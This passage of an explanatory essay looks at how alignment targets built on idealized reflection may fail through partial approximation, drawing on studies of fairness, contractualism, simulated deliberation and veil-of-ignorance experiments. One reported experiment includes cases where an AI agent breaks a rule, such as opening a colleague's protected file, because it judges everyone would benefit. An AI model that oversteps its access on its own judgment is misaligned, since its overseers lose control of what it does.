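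Even if adding a feature of the ideal always made things better, designers could not rank the alternatives just by counting features. They would know that knowledge and goodwill together are better than either alone, but not whether knowledge alone is better than goodwill alone. It would also be hard to confirm that adding a feature never makes things worse. With ten features that can each be present or absent, designers would have to make 5,120 comparisons.

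People can also rely on approximation when they are already very close to an ideal and value doesn't jump suddenly. Hammerton and Patra give the example of a saver whose adviser recommends putting $1,000 into a retirement fund, but who has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, $900 is a good substitute. If it instead pays a single $1,000 bonus to those who contribute at least $1,000, the saver gets no bonus and would have done better to keep the money.

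In the example with Fred, having 90% of full goodwill, along with full knowledge, is worth 9.2, compared with 10 for the ideal. So almost reaching the ideal can be nearly as good as reaching it, although getting closer from far away may do harm. To rely on this, designers need some idea of how close they are. If they have left out a condition that nobody has thought of, they may be further away than they believe.

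### Fairness measures that copied a just world

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem when they tried to make algorithms fair. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe much of that research as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose a feature they would expect in a fair world, such as equal admission rates for men and women. They measure how far an algorithm's decisions depart from it and adjust the algorithm to reduce the gap.

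Fazelpour and Lipton's main example is an algorithm for admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The algorithm has to admit men and women at the same rate without using their gender, so it relies on characteristics correlated with gender, such as an applicant's field. It favours applicants in fields with more women, like human–computer interaction, and marks down those in fields with more men, like machine learning. This hurts women who apply to study machine learning, the field that most needs more women.

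Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply. Of the women, 150 choose human–computer interaction and 50 choose machine learning, while the men do the reverse. The programme would admit 20% of the women and 30% of the men in both fields. The algorithm closes the overall gap by raising everyone's chances in human–computer interaction by 10 percentage points and lowering everyone's chances in machine learning by the same amount.

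| | Women admitted before | Women admitted after | Men admitted before | Men admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–computer interaction | 30 of 150 | 45 of 150 | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Machine learning | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 50 of 200 |

The programme now admits a quarter of each group, as it might in a fair world. But women in machine learning are half as likely to be admitted as before, and their share of new students in that field falls from 18% to 14%. Within each field, the gap between men and women is as large as before.

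A judge who denied parole to everyone would satisfy a test of equal treatment while violating the rights of many prisoners. Fazelpour and Lipton also point out that two gaps of the same size may have different causes and so need different remedies. Other researchers had proved that several measures of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. Fazelpour and Lipton think this shows only that one decision-maker cannot make an unjust world ideal in every respect, not that fairness is impossible, as some people concluded. Reducing one gap may widen another, so people need a reason beyond the ideal itself to care more about one of them.

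The debate has widened since 2020. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, put the choice between ideal and nonideal methods first in a list of questions to ask about fairness. They also review research on how today's decisions affect later ones, such as how a music school's admissions influence who becomes a musician. This research is close to what Fazelpour and Lipton asked for, though researchers still use many measures and disagree about them. By 2025, Pattison was treating fixed fairness benchmarks as an early stage of machine learning, before developers of language models turned to comparing answers. The admissions case so does not describe how most developers now train chatbots, but it is still good evidence that an algorithm can match one feature of a just world and harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

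### Distance in values

Defenders of ideals reply that cases like this rely on the wrong measure of distance from the ideal. If everyone always acted justly, there would be no victims of injustice to compensate. An actual society that abolished compensation would resemble that ideal more closely, but hardly anyone would call it more just. One way to avoid this result is to change the ideal. The philosopher Ben Laurence compares a just society to a body with a good immune system rather than one that never falls ill, because a just society can deal with injustices when they occur. A more general solution is to keep the ideal and measure distance by the values that make it attractive. If the measure is how little oppression there is, a society with compensation may well be closer to the ideal than one without. Similarly, a university could ask how far women's opportunities fall short instead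 of whether admission rates match.

Barrett argues that this reply leads to a dilemma. If we measure a society's distance from the ideal by resemblance, the society may get worse as it comes closer. If we measure distance by values, coming closer is always an improvement, but the ideal becomes redundant, as it did for the committee choosing an alignment target.

Political philosophers can accept this easily if they are willing to give up the ideal as a benchmark and compare societies by freedom and equality instead. Designers of computed reflection do not have this alternative. They want an AI to work out what people would value because they do not know, so they cannot use the answer to measure how good a partial reflection is. They can only measure how closely the process resembles the ideal one, for example by how many facts the simulated people have or how long they think. The problem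 of second best is therefore harder for them to avoid, and they need separate evidence that people judge better with more facts or time. They can find that evidence only in cases where someone can check the judgements.

### Approximating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) base their proposal in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* on approximation. Contractualists hold that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. Since this is impossible, Levine and colleagues want an AI to choose among less demanding methods according to how much is at stake and how unusual the case is.

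The AI could bring actual people together, as a citizens' assembly does, simulate their negotiation, or work out what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. The method that takes the least effort is to apply a rule people have already agreed on. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but on New Year's Eve someone invites all the neighbours to a party and they all agree to a late night. An AI that only applied the rule would stop the party, whereas one that understood the rule as a shortcut to an agreement would let it continue.

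Levine and colleagues measure how good an arrangement *x* is by multiplying together what each person gains from it compared with not cooperating. This is the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. The AI should choose the method *m* that maximizes

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)],

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method produces, Δu is a person's gain, C is the cost of using the method, and E is the expected value. For example, if a rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3 at no cost, it scores 6. If a simulated negotiation gives them 3 and 4 but costs 7, it scores 12 − 7 = 5, so the AI should use the rule.

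This formula's recommendation can depend on the units used to measure people's gains. Suppose we measure the first person's gains in units half as large, so that 2 becomes 4 and 3 becomes 6. The rule now scores 12 and the negotiation scores 24 − 7 = 17, so the AI should negotiate, although only the units have changed. Without the subtraction for computing time, the change of units would not affect which arrangement has the larger product. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state their framework, but any version that subtracts computing time from people's gains needs a common scale for both.

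Levine and colleagues also ran an experiment, for which they wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague cannot be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, the AI has to break a rule for everyone to benefit. They gave four language models each case with different instructions.

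| Instruction | Accuracy | Text produced |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without explicit reasoning | Fairly high, but lower on hard cases | Very little |
| Apply the relevant rules | Nearly perfect on easy cases, low on hard ones | Little |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect on both | Most |
| Choose a method first | High | Between rules and negotiation |

The instruction to choose a method helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model. So models can follow these instructions and save effort on easy cases. The result is weaker evidence that they approximate an ideal agreement, because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist solution. The people in the stories are fictional, so nobody could ask them. A model might also do well by checking only whether everyone gains from breaking the rule, without simulating much of a negotiation. Levine and colleagues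 acknowledge that they need a wider range of cases, and more work to establish that the extra effort caused the better answers.

Contractualists also do not all have the same ideal. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) starts from T. M. Scanlon's view that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, and treats simulated bargaining as a practical way to apply this test. But bargaining and Scanlon's test can favour different arrangements. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 1 and 20, and another gives them 4 each. The Nash product, which multiplies the gains, is 20 for the first and 16 for the second, so it favours the first. But the person who gains only 1 might reasonably reject that arrangement. In that case, an AI that got better at maximizing the product would move away from Scanlon's ideal.

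Models do not seem to reason this way unless told to. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found no case among 621 in which a model relied only on contractarian reasoning, which derives morality from agreements. When the researchers asked three models to do so in 90 scenarios, all three could. Developers who want an AI to approximate an agreement will therefore probably have to train or instruct it to.

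### Testing whether effort helps

Levine and colleagues compared different methods, so they did not show that any one method improves with more effort. To test whether one does, researchers could recruit groups with real disputes, such as neighbours who disagree about noise, and give them good information, a fair chair and plenty of time. They would keep the groups' settlements secret and ask an AI to predict each one by simulating the negotiation for 1, 10 and 100 rounds.

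If the AI matched 60% of the settlements after one round, 70% after 10 and 80% in the longest simulation, each increase in rounds would have improved its predictions. If it instead matched only 52% after 10 rounds, the longest simulation would still be the best, but anyone who could run only 10 rounds would do better to stop after one. Researchers should also report the results separately for poorer or less powerful parties, since the average could rise while predictions about them got worse. The test would show only whether the AI gets closer to what people decide under good conditions, because the settlements are not ideal agreements.

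The researchers could test for the problem with Fred by varying knowledge and goodwill separately. They would run each simulation four times, with and without extra facts about the other side, and with and without an instruction to treat the other side's interests as equal to one's own. If extra facts improved the predictions only with that instruction, designers would know not to add facts alone. If the facts helped either way, designers would have some reason to think that this step toward the ideal is safe, at least for disputes like those tested.

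## What experiments show about simulated and actual deliberation

Researchers have begun to compare simulated discussions with real ones. Their results are easy to overinterpret because an AI can "predict what people think" in three senses. Suppose a woman opposes a new nuclear reactor. An AI might predict what she would tell a pollster today, or what she would say after a weekend of discussion with people who disagree. It might also claim to know what she would conclude after a kind of ideal reflection that nobody has ever carried out. A pollster can check the first prediction by asking her, and organizers can check the second by holding the discussion. Computed reflection depends on the third claim, which nobody can check in this way.

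### What people conclude when they do deliberate

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it could consider an issue more deeply. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users. It summarizes earlier findings that participants learn facts and that their average opinions often shift substantially. Opposing sides can also move closer together on complex policies, as distinct from symbolic issues that are mainly about identity.

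In September 2019, more than 500 American voters travelled to Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. According to *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026), they read briefings vetted by experts from both parties, discussed five subjects, including immigration and health care, in small moderated groups, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Fishkin and his co-authors write in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that some of the results surprised them. Participants became less hostile to the other party. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that on five statements about that party's supporters, such as that they don't think clearly, hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

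*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared the participants with a control group about a year later and found differences in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. It attributes these differences to the participants' greater political engagement. Their new opinions seem to have lasted less well. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching website, describes the moderation of attitudes as a short-run effect and asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". The participants may have reached a better judgement and then lost it under everyday pressures, or the unusual weekend may have produced a judgement that was no better. A survey cannot show which happened, so it is unclear whether an AI designed to identify the participants' considered views should predict those they held on the last day or those they held a year later.

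In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, 57.0% of those who chose a side favoured resuming. This rose to 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2% after a three-day session. Some panelists may have changed their minds in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals, but this can't be checked because the organizers released individual answers only from the first survey.

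Polls like these give people two of the conditions for idealized reflection, better information and an impartial moderator, but only for a few days. Participants also keep their loyalties and jobs, and tenants who speak freely during the poll still have the same landlords afterward.

### AI as a mediator

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, helps small groups find a statement they can all support. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Three to five people in the United Kingdom each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model drafts a group statement, each person criticizes it, and the model revises it. A second model predicts which statements the participants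 will endorse.

The study took place in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators, a modest advantage over the 50% or so expected if people had no preference.

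The procedure gives every participant an equal hearing, since nobody can interrupt and the model reads everything. But the participants never talk to each other or see each other's opinions or criticisms, which is why the high-status jurors in Sanders's studies could not dominate such a group. The experiment does not show that an AI could do without the participants, who wrote every opinion and criticism.

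*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports several criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas did not want deliberation to be organized around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the designers' choices about training data, what to maximize and how to combine opinions all assume some view of what deliberation is for. The Habermas Machine's developers accept part of this in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), where they leave other vital parts of deliberation to human moderators or separate systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a different study, in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study did not show participants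 what an AI mediator produces.

Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how many people can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate this work to AI representatives. Jarrett and colleagues had already tested one step of such a process, in which a model is given a draft statement and a person's opinion and writes that person's criticism of the draft. They used records of 1,662 sessions with 2,290 participants, training models on the criticisms that 1,828 of them wrote and testing on the other 462. One participant, for example, accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's output included the same worry, while the smaller one's only expressed agreement with the draft.

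Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative doesn't have to reproduce a person's words, as long as the group ends up with a statement its members value just as much. The trained models did well by this standard, since replacing a whole group's criticisms with simulated ones reduced the members' predicted approval little or not at all. However, another model predicted that approval, and nobody asked the members. The mediator also tends to ignore unusual criticisms, which makes a single representative's errors harder to notice. The group's statement might be the same whether or not the dialysis patient's representative mentioned her dialysis. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulation and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in actual decisions.

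### Simulated people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI can predict people's present answers. In the study, 1,052 American adults each spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in surveys. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then predicted each person's answers to further questions. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes, it matched 72.8% of their answers. When given only demographic details, it matched 60.4%.

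People who retook the survey two weeks later gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so a simulation could hardly do much better. A forecaster who always chose the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The interviews and surveys therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, whereas demographic details hardly helped.

The extra information did not help in games where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust another player. The simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most. This gap is worrying for anyone who wants to simulate deliberation, because much deliberation concerns what people will give up for others. Park and colleagues also impose no idealized condition. They predict what people say now, with whatever ignorance and prejudice those people have.

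Wali and Tayyab tested whether models can predict how people's survey answers change. They gave five models 13 facts about each participant in America in One Room, asked the survey questions, supplied the briefing materials and asked again. The real participants had become 0.21 points less hostile to the other party.

| Model | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
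| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, DeepSeek hardly moved, and the others moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far. GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong on four of the five questions about the other party but only 12 of the 47 about policy. Wali and Tayyab think the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing.

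Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini then both became 0.75 points less hostile. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. But the irrelevant articles moved the simulated voters more than three times as far as a weekend of political discussion moved the real ones, so even a change in the right direction may have little to do with arguments.

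The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models had only the briefing, while the real voters also talked to each other and to experts. When Wali and Tayyab let simulated voters respond to each other, GPT-5.1 came closer to the human result, but Gemini overshot it by a factor of 18. They tested three of the models on only 100 simulated people, and developers have since released stronger models than any of the five.

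### Simulated groups

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including more recent ones such as GPT-6-sol, on whole discussions. Each group had six simulated Koreans, three on each side of a policy question, who spoke in turn for three rounds. The agents answered one another's points, and 35% to 50% of them changed sides.

Jang and colleagues reran the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier speeches. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same division of opinion as before, even though the agents could not have persuaded each other. Other models rated these monologues at least as respectful and well justified as the discussions. So a reader could not tell from a thoughtful transcript whether the agents had influenced each other.

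Jang and colleagues then simulated the Shin-Kori panel. They built 498 agents from the records of actual respondents, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and discussed them in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
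|---|---|---|---|
| Actual panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range of all six models | 29–89 | 34–63 | 31–49 |

After reading, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were both close to the panel, but their support had fallen while the panel's had risen. Checking only that stage would have made them look accurate. After discussion, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it. Assuming that nobody would change their mind would have missed the panel's final figure by 2.2 points, while the closest model missed it by about 10.

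When Jang and colleagues asked the six models directly, all of them correctly stated what the panel had recommended, so lack of knowledge does not explain their failure. The way the agents respond to each other may partly explain it. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when an opposing argument came from "another participant" than when the same argument had no named source. When the argument was labelled as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% changed sides.

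A simulation can give everyone equal turns and remove fatigue and the fear of a boss, which no actual meeting can fully do. These advantages matter little if the agents ignore each other's arguments. But the simulated discussion was much simpler than the real one, which had moderators and expert presentations. Agents built from two-hour interviews, like those of Park and colleagues, might also do better than agents built from five facts. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider, though they could not test how well this works.

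### Choosing principles behind a veil

Some experimenters withhold information from participants instead of giving them more. Iason Gabriel proposed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people could choose principles for AI from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing how the principles would affect them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023).

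Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money with the help of an AI assistant. Some members' fields had many trees and others had few. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the most. In the control condition, participants knew their own field before choosing, while in the other condition they learned it only afterwards. The other three members were computer programs, but participants knew this during the game only in the fourth study.

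In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high as in the control condition in the first study, and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. The large second study found odds 2.6 times as high, which would mean about 72% chose to help the worst-off if half the control group did. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B", showed only charts of their effects, and found no significant difference. The veil therefore seems to work partly through the words that describe the choice.

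Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice, by assigning each person a new field after the harvest and asking which principle they would choose next. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the worst-off and benefited from it, but would lose by it with their new field. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% in the control condition. This resembles what Rawls predicted, but people in the control condition who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst-off out of self-interest, and we would expect them to switch when they got a rich one. The veil may therefore have affected who chose the principle as well as how firmly they held it.

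The veil in this experiment hid only a person's field. Participants still knew their moral and political views, which Rawls would have hidden, and they did not discuss the choice with anyone. Participants chose between only two principles, and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50.

An older experiment suggests that the number of options matters. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students choose among four principles for distributing income. Of 34 groups, 23 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and only one chose to maximize the income of the worst-off. Some of Weidinger's participants might also have chosen a guaranteed minimum if it had been offered.

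*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with AI agents. The guaranteed minimum won again, in 29 of 33 groups, and three groups failed to agree, compared with seven of the 34 human groups. But the result depended on the choice of model and language, which had no equivalent in the experiment with students. With American models, 21 of 33 groups chose the guaranteed minimum and four chose to maximize the lowest income. With Chinese models, the figures were 15 and 14. When the agents used Spanish, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement, compared with four in English.

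It is also unclear what a veil of ignorance hides from an AI agent. A student who might end up poor has a reason to want a minimum income, but the agents played for symbolic payoffs and had no income to lose. Their agreement with the students may therefore reflect what people have written about fairness more than reasoning under uncertainty.

### From a weekend to ideal reflection

Suppose that better models succeed where these failed, and predict both people's present answers and the results of deliberative polls. This would still be weak evidence that they know what people would conclude after ideal reflection, because very different accounts of how people think can agree about a weekend. Imagine that support for a policy is 50% before any discussion, 55% after one day and 60% after three. Two formulas for support after *d* days fit these figures exactly:

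50 + 20*d*/(*d* + 3) and 50 + 5 log₂(*d* + 1).

After a week, the two formulas give 64% and 65%, a difference too small to detect in a survey of a few hundred people. After 1,023 days, the formula with the fraction gives about 70% and the one with the logarithm gives 100%, and 1,023 days is just under three years, while people planning a long reflection have centuries in mind.

More time is also the easiest idealized condition to extrapolate. Nobody has observed people with full information, or people who have become who they wished they were, so models have no records to learn from. If there are several reasonable ways to idealize a person, as Carlsmith thinks, there may be no single conclusion to predict.

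How much a success should count depends on how often a model without any insight into ideal reflection would also succeed. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that an AI has this insight, and that it would predict a weekend's result correctly 90% of the time with the insight and 50% of the time without it. A correct prediction then raises the chance to only 17%, while a wrong one lowers it to 2%. If an AI without the insight would be right just 10% of the time, a correct prediction would raise the chance to 50%. The Shin-Kori poll is an undemanding test, because a model that assumed nobody changes their mind would nearly have passed it. The models failed this test, which is stronger evidence against their having the insight than a success would have been for it.

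The best argument for counting such successes as evidence is that people can often extrapolate reasonably once they understand how something works. Suppose a model trained only on weekend discussions correctly predicted, in advance, what assemblies would decide after a month and then after a year, on several subjects and in several countries. It would probably have learned something general about how people respond to reasons, and it would be sensible to trust its predictions for discussions a little longer than any yet held. Some evidence suggests that models can predict the effects of new experiences. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which AI personas reproduced 76% of the main effects from published marketing experiments, although the models' training data may have included reports of the results.

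This case is strongest for what Yudkowsky calls short distances, where people would readily agree once they heard the explanation. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, and plenty of people have changed their minds after learning such facts, so a model's record of predicting them is good evidence of how well it would predict him. The evidence gets weaker as the imagined person becomes less like anyone who has taken part in an experiment. Even if a model could predict how a town would vote on a reactor after a year of discussion, we would still know little about what its residents would want after a thousand years.

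## Whether a distant ideal can guide the next step

Even if people knew what they would want after a thousand years of reflection, they would still have to decide what to do this year. Simmons thought an ideal helps with such decisions by serving as a long-term goal. Without one, a society that makes only immediate improvements can miss the best arrangement, just as a climber who always walks uphill may end up on a lesser peak. Gerald Gaus accepted that there are many peaks, but argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that people can judge only social arrangements close to their own.

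### When a gain leads away from the ideal

Gaus (2018) explains his model with an example adapted from the social scientist Scott Page. A society has to decide how to supply public goods such as roads, supply private goods, set incomes and allocate jobs. It can leave each decision to the market, to officials or to voters, which gives 81 possible societies. In the present society, officials supply public goods and the market does everything else. One theorist's ideal is a kind of market socialism in which voters decide everything except the supply of private goods. The table lists five of the societies in this theorist's order, with the ideal last. The justice scores are invented.

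| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials set incomes | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Present society | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Voters choose public goods | Voters | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Both changes | Voters | Market | Officials | Market | Unknown |
| Ideal | Voters | Market | Voters | Voters | 100 |

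If voters take over public goods, the society looks more like the ideal, but the rich may use their money to control the votes. If officials set incomes instead, they become a powerful elite, but incomes are fairer. So the society can gain 10 points by moving away from the ideal or lose 10 by moving toward it. Gaus calls this "The Choice". The theorist may sometimes take the gain, but if she always does, the ideal is not guiding her.

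How often people face this choice depends on how much institutions affect one another. Gaus uses a model by the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, in which N is the number of institutions and K is how many others influence what each one contributes to justice. If K is 0, a society that keeps making improvements will reach the highest possible score. If K is N − 1, changing one institution alters what all the others contribute, so a society's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. In the example, each society has eight neighbours that differ from it in one decision. Each therefore has a one-in-nine chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours, so on average nine of the 81 societies are peaks. With ten kinds of decision, there are 59,049 societies and about 2,800 peaks. Actual institutions are less interdependent than this, but Elinor and Vincent Ostrom stressed, after long fieldwork,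 that rules depend heavily on one another.

Some of Gaus's critics think people can often make local improvements and pursue an ideal at the same time. They are probably right, but people don't need an ideal to choose a reform that is already a local improvement. The ideal affects their choice only when pursuing it conflicts with making local improvements.

When the distant ideal and the next step conflict, Gaus asks how the theorist can know that the fifth society in the table scores 100 if she cannot score the fourth. Social scientists have mostly studied societies where the market supplies private goods and sets most incomes. Gaus thinks people who reached the fourth society would almost certainly revise their opinion of the fifth.

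The conflict also depends on how the theorist orders the societies. If someone else placed the society where officials set incomes between the present one and the ideal, the gain of 10 points would be a step forward. Gaus concludes that people with different perspectives can help each other off poor peaks. However, *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that a diverse society sees more possibilities but disagrees about what to look for. Gaus suggests that ideas can still spread through intermediaries. An evangelical Christian and a militant atheist may dismiss each other but still learn from each other through a Catholic scientist and her secular colleague.

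### How sure a society has to be

Suppose local reforms can take a society to a score of 7. Another course leads down through a valley toward a distant peak. If the peak is where people think it is, they reach 9, and if not, they end up at 3. If they have probability *p* of being right, crossing the valley is worth 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 3 + 6*p*. This is more than 7 only if *p* is above two-thirds. A society that is 60% sure should therefore choose local reforms, even though it is probably right about the peak.

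More generally, if local reform reaches L, a successful crossing reaches R and a failed one reaches W, then the crossing is worth attempting only if *p* exceeds (L − W)/(R − W). A higher peak lowers this threshold. If the peak were 27 instead of 9, *p* would only have to exceed one-sixth. But people use the same uncertain theory to estimate the peak's height and its location, so a theorist could justify almost any sacrifice by describing a good enough destination. Making failure less harmful is a safer way to lower the threshold. If people who found no peak could turn back and still reach 6, *p* would only have to exceed one-third.

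Gaus would doubt that they can estimate *p*. He thinks that, for the most part, people can assign useful probabilities only to societies near their own. Suppose they can say only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.9. The crossing is then worth between 4.8 and 8.4, and they cannot tell from the calculation whether to go. Gaus's doubt has less force when a reform would be new to one country but is ordinary in others. A government without public health insurance can study many countries that have it, but it would have no example to study if it wanted to abolish both markets and officials.

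Wiens, who warns that metaphors can lead people to overlook parts of a problem, uses a simpler model in which people rank the feasible societies and choose the best. The model has no distances between societies, so improving society cannot conflict with getting closer to the ideal. Gaus replies that people cannot rank societies they know so little about. A manufacturer that knows equally little about radically different designs has a few engineers try them while most make small improvements. If all the engineers made small improvements, the company might perfect its Betamax video recorder but miss a better design. A country cannot divide its efforts so easily, since it has only one national government, but its regions can try different things.

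### Two objections to distant targets

Barrett sets out two objections to using an ideal as a target. According to the *epistemic objection*, people do not know enough to pursue an ideal. He imagines three people who accept all of Rawls's principles. One thinks a free market would realize them best, another prefers a welfare state and the third prefers socialism, so they disagree about whether nationalizing health care would be progress. To settle the disagreement, they need to know which institutions would be ideal, which of those their society could reach, and which steps lead there. If they are 80% sure of each answer, assuming the earlier ones are right, they are only 51% sure of all three. To be two-thirds sure overall, they would have to be about 87% sure of each.

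Few people can be that sure about the distant future. Barrett cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which even the most talented forecasters did little better than chance on questions much more than ten years ahead. Social change is particularly hard to predict because opponents of a reform act to counter it, and because new technology changes what institutions can do.

The *moving target objection* is that people's idea of the ideal will probably change as they pursue it, or that changing conditions will make different institutions ideal. A society might know exactly where the peak is today but face a 1% chance each year that it will move permanently. If crossing the valley takes 50 years, the chance that the peak will still be in the same place is about 61%. This society should not set out, even though it starts with perfect knowledge. The steps people have already taken may also make the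 new peak harder to reach.

Defenders of targets reply that an ideal can be incomplete, describing only a few features that a just society must have, whatever else is true of it. Barrett answers that nobody needs an ideal to find the obvious features, such as the absence of slavery, and that the less obvious ones depend on the rest of the society. For example, a theorist might leave affirmative action out of the ideal because a just society has no unfair disadvantages to correct. But if no society can eliminate all such disadvantages, the best achievable society might need affirmative action permanently.

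Another reply is that an ideal can be provisional, a best guess that people revise as they learn. Barrett thinks those who give this reply admit the problem but don't solve it. He quotes Karl Popper, who pointed out that if people change their aim on the way, they may find that their earlier steps led away from the new one, and that this can happen again after every change.

Barrett argues that the best guess about the ideal is often not the best thing to aim for, though he does not deny that people reasonably begin long projects whose goals they expect to revise. Suppose a doctor can give a patient one of two drugs. The first has a small chance of curing the disease completely and a high chance of doing nothing for it and causing serious side effects. The second will very likely help a great deal but cannot cure the disease. The doctor should usually choose the second, although this rules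 out a complete cure.

### Getting better at improving

Barrett proposes that societies pursue long-term justice by becoming better at improving. He favours reforms that people can learn from and reverse, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He also wants different regions to try different policies. He is wary of constitutional clauses that nobody can amend and of policies that create powerful groups with a stake in keeping them.

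The valley example shows how valuable such experiments can be. If a society is 60% sure that the peak is there, crossing is worth 6.6 on average and staying is worth 7. Suppose it can find out by sending one region ahead, which lowers the whole society's score by 0.5. There is a 60% chance that everyone follows and reaches 9, and a 40% chance that they stay at 7. This averages 8.2, or 7.7 after subtracting the 0.5, which is better than staying or crossing without a trial. But the society can now reach at most 8.5, and it may have to accept some injustice in the region that goes first. A real trial would also be less conclusive, since a policy might work in one region only because its neighbours do something else.

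Barrett admits that people can use knowledge and flexibility for bad ends. A region that experiments with policing might discover how to stop protests, and rules that make reform easy might also make it easy to abolish elections. He therefore wants societies to have ways to keep what reduces injustice while leaving other things open to change. But people have to agree on what counts as reducing injustice. Sen's comparisons may be enough where most people already agree, but where they don't, a society that is good at learning may just get better at pursuing the aims of whoever is in charge.

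### What a computed ideal would leave unknown

An AI that worked out people's idealized values might supply the missing standard, but it would not settle which institutions to build. The three followers of Rawls, for example, agree on principles but disagree about health care. Before crossing a valley, a society has to be right about what its members would value, which reachable institutions would realize those values, and which steps lead to them. If it is 80% sure of each, it is 51% sure of all three. An AI that removed all doubt about values would raise this to only 64%.

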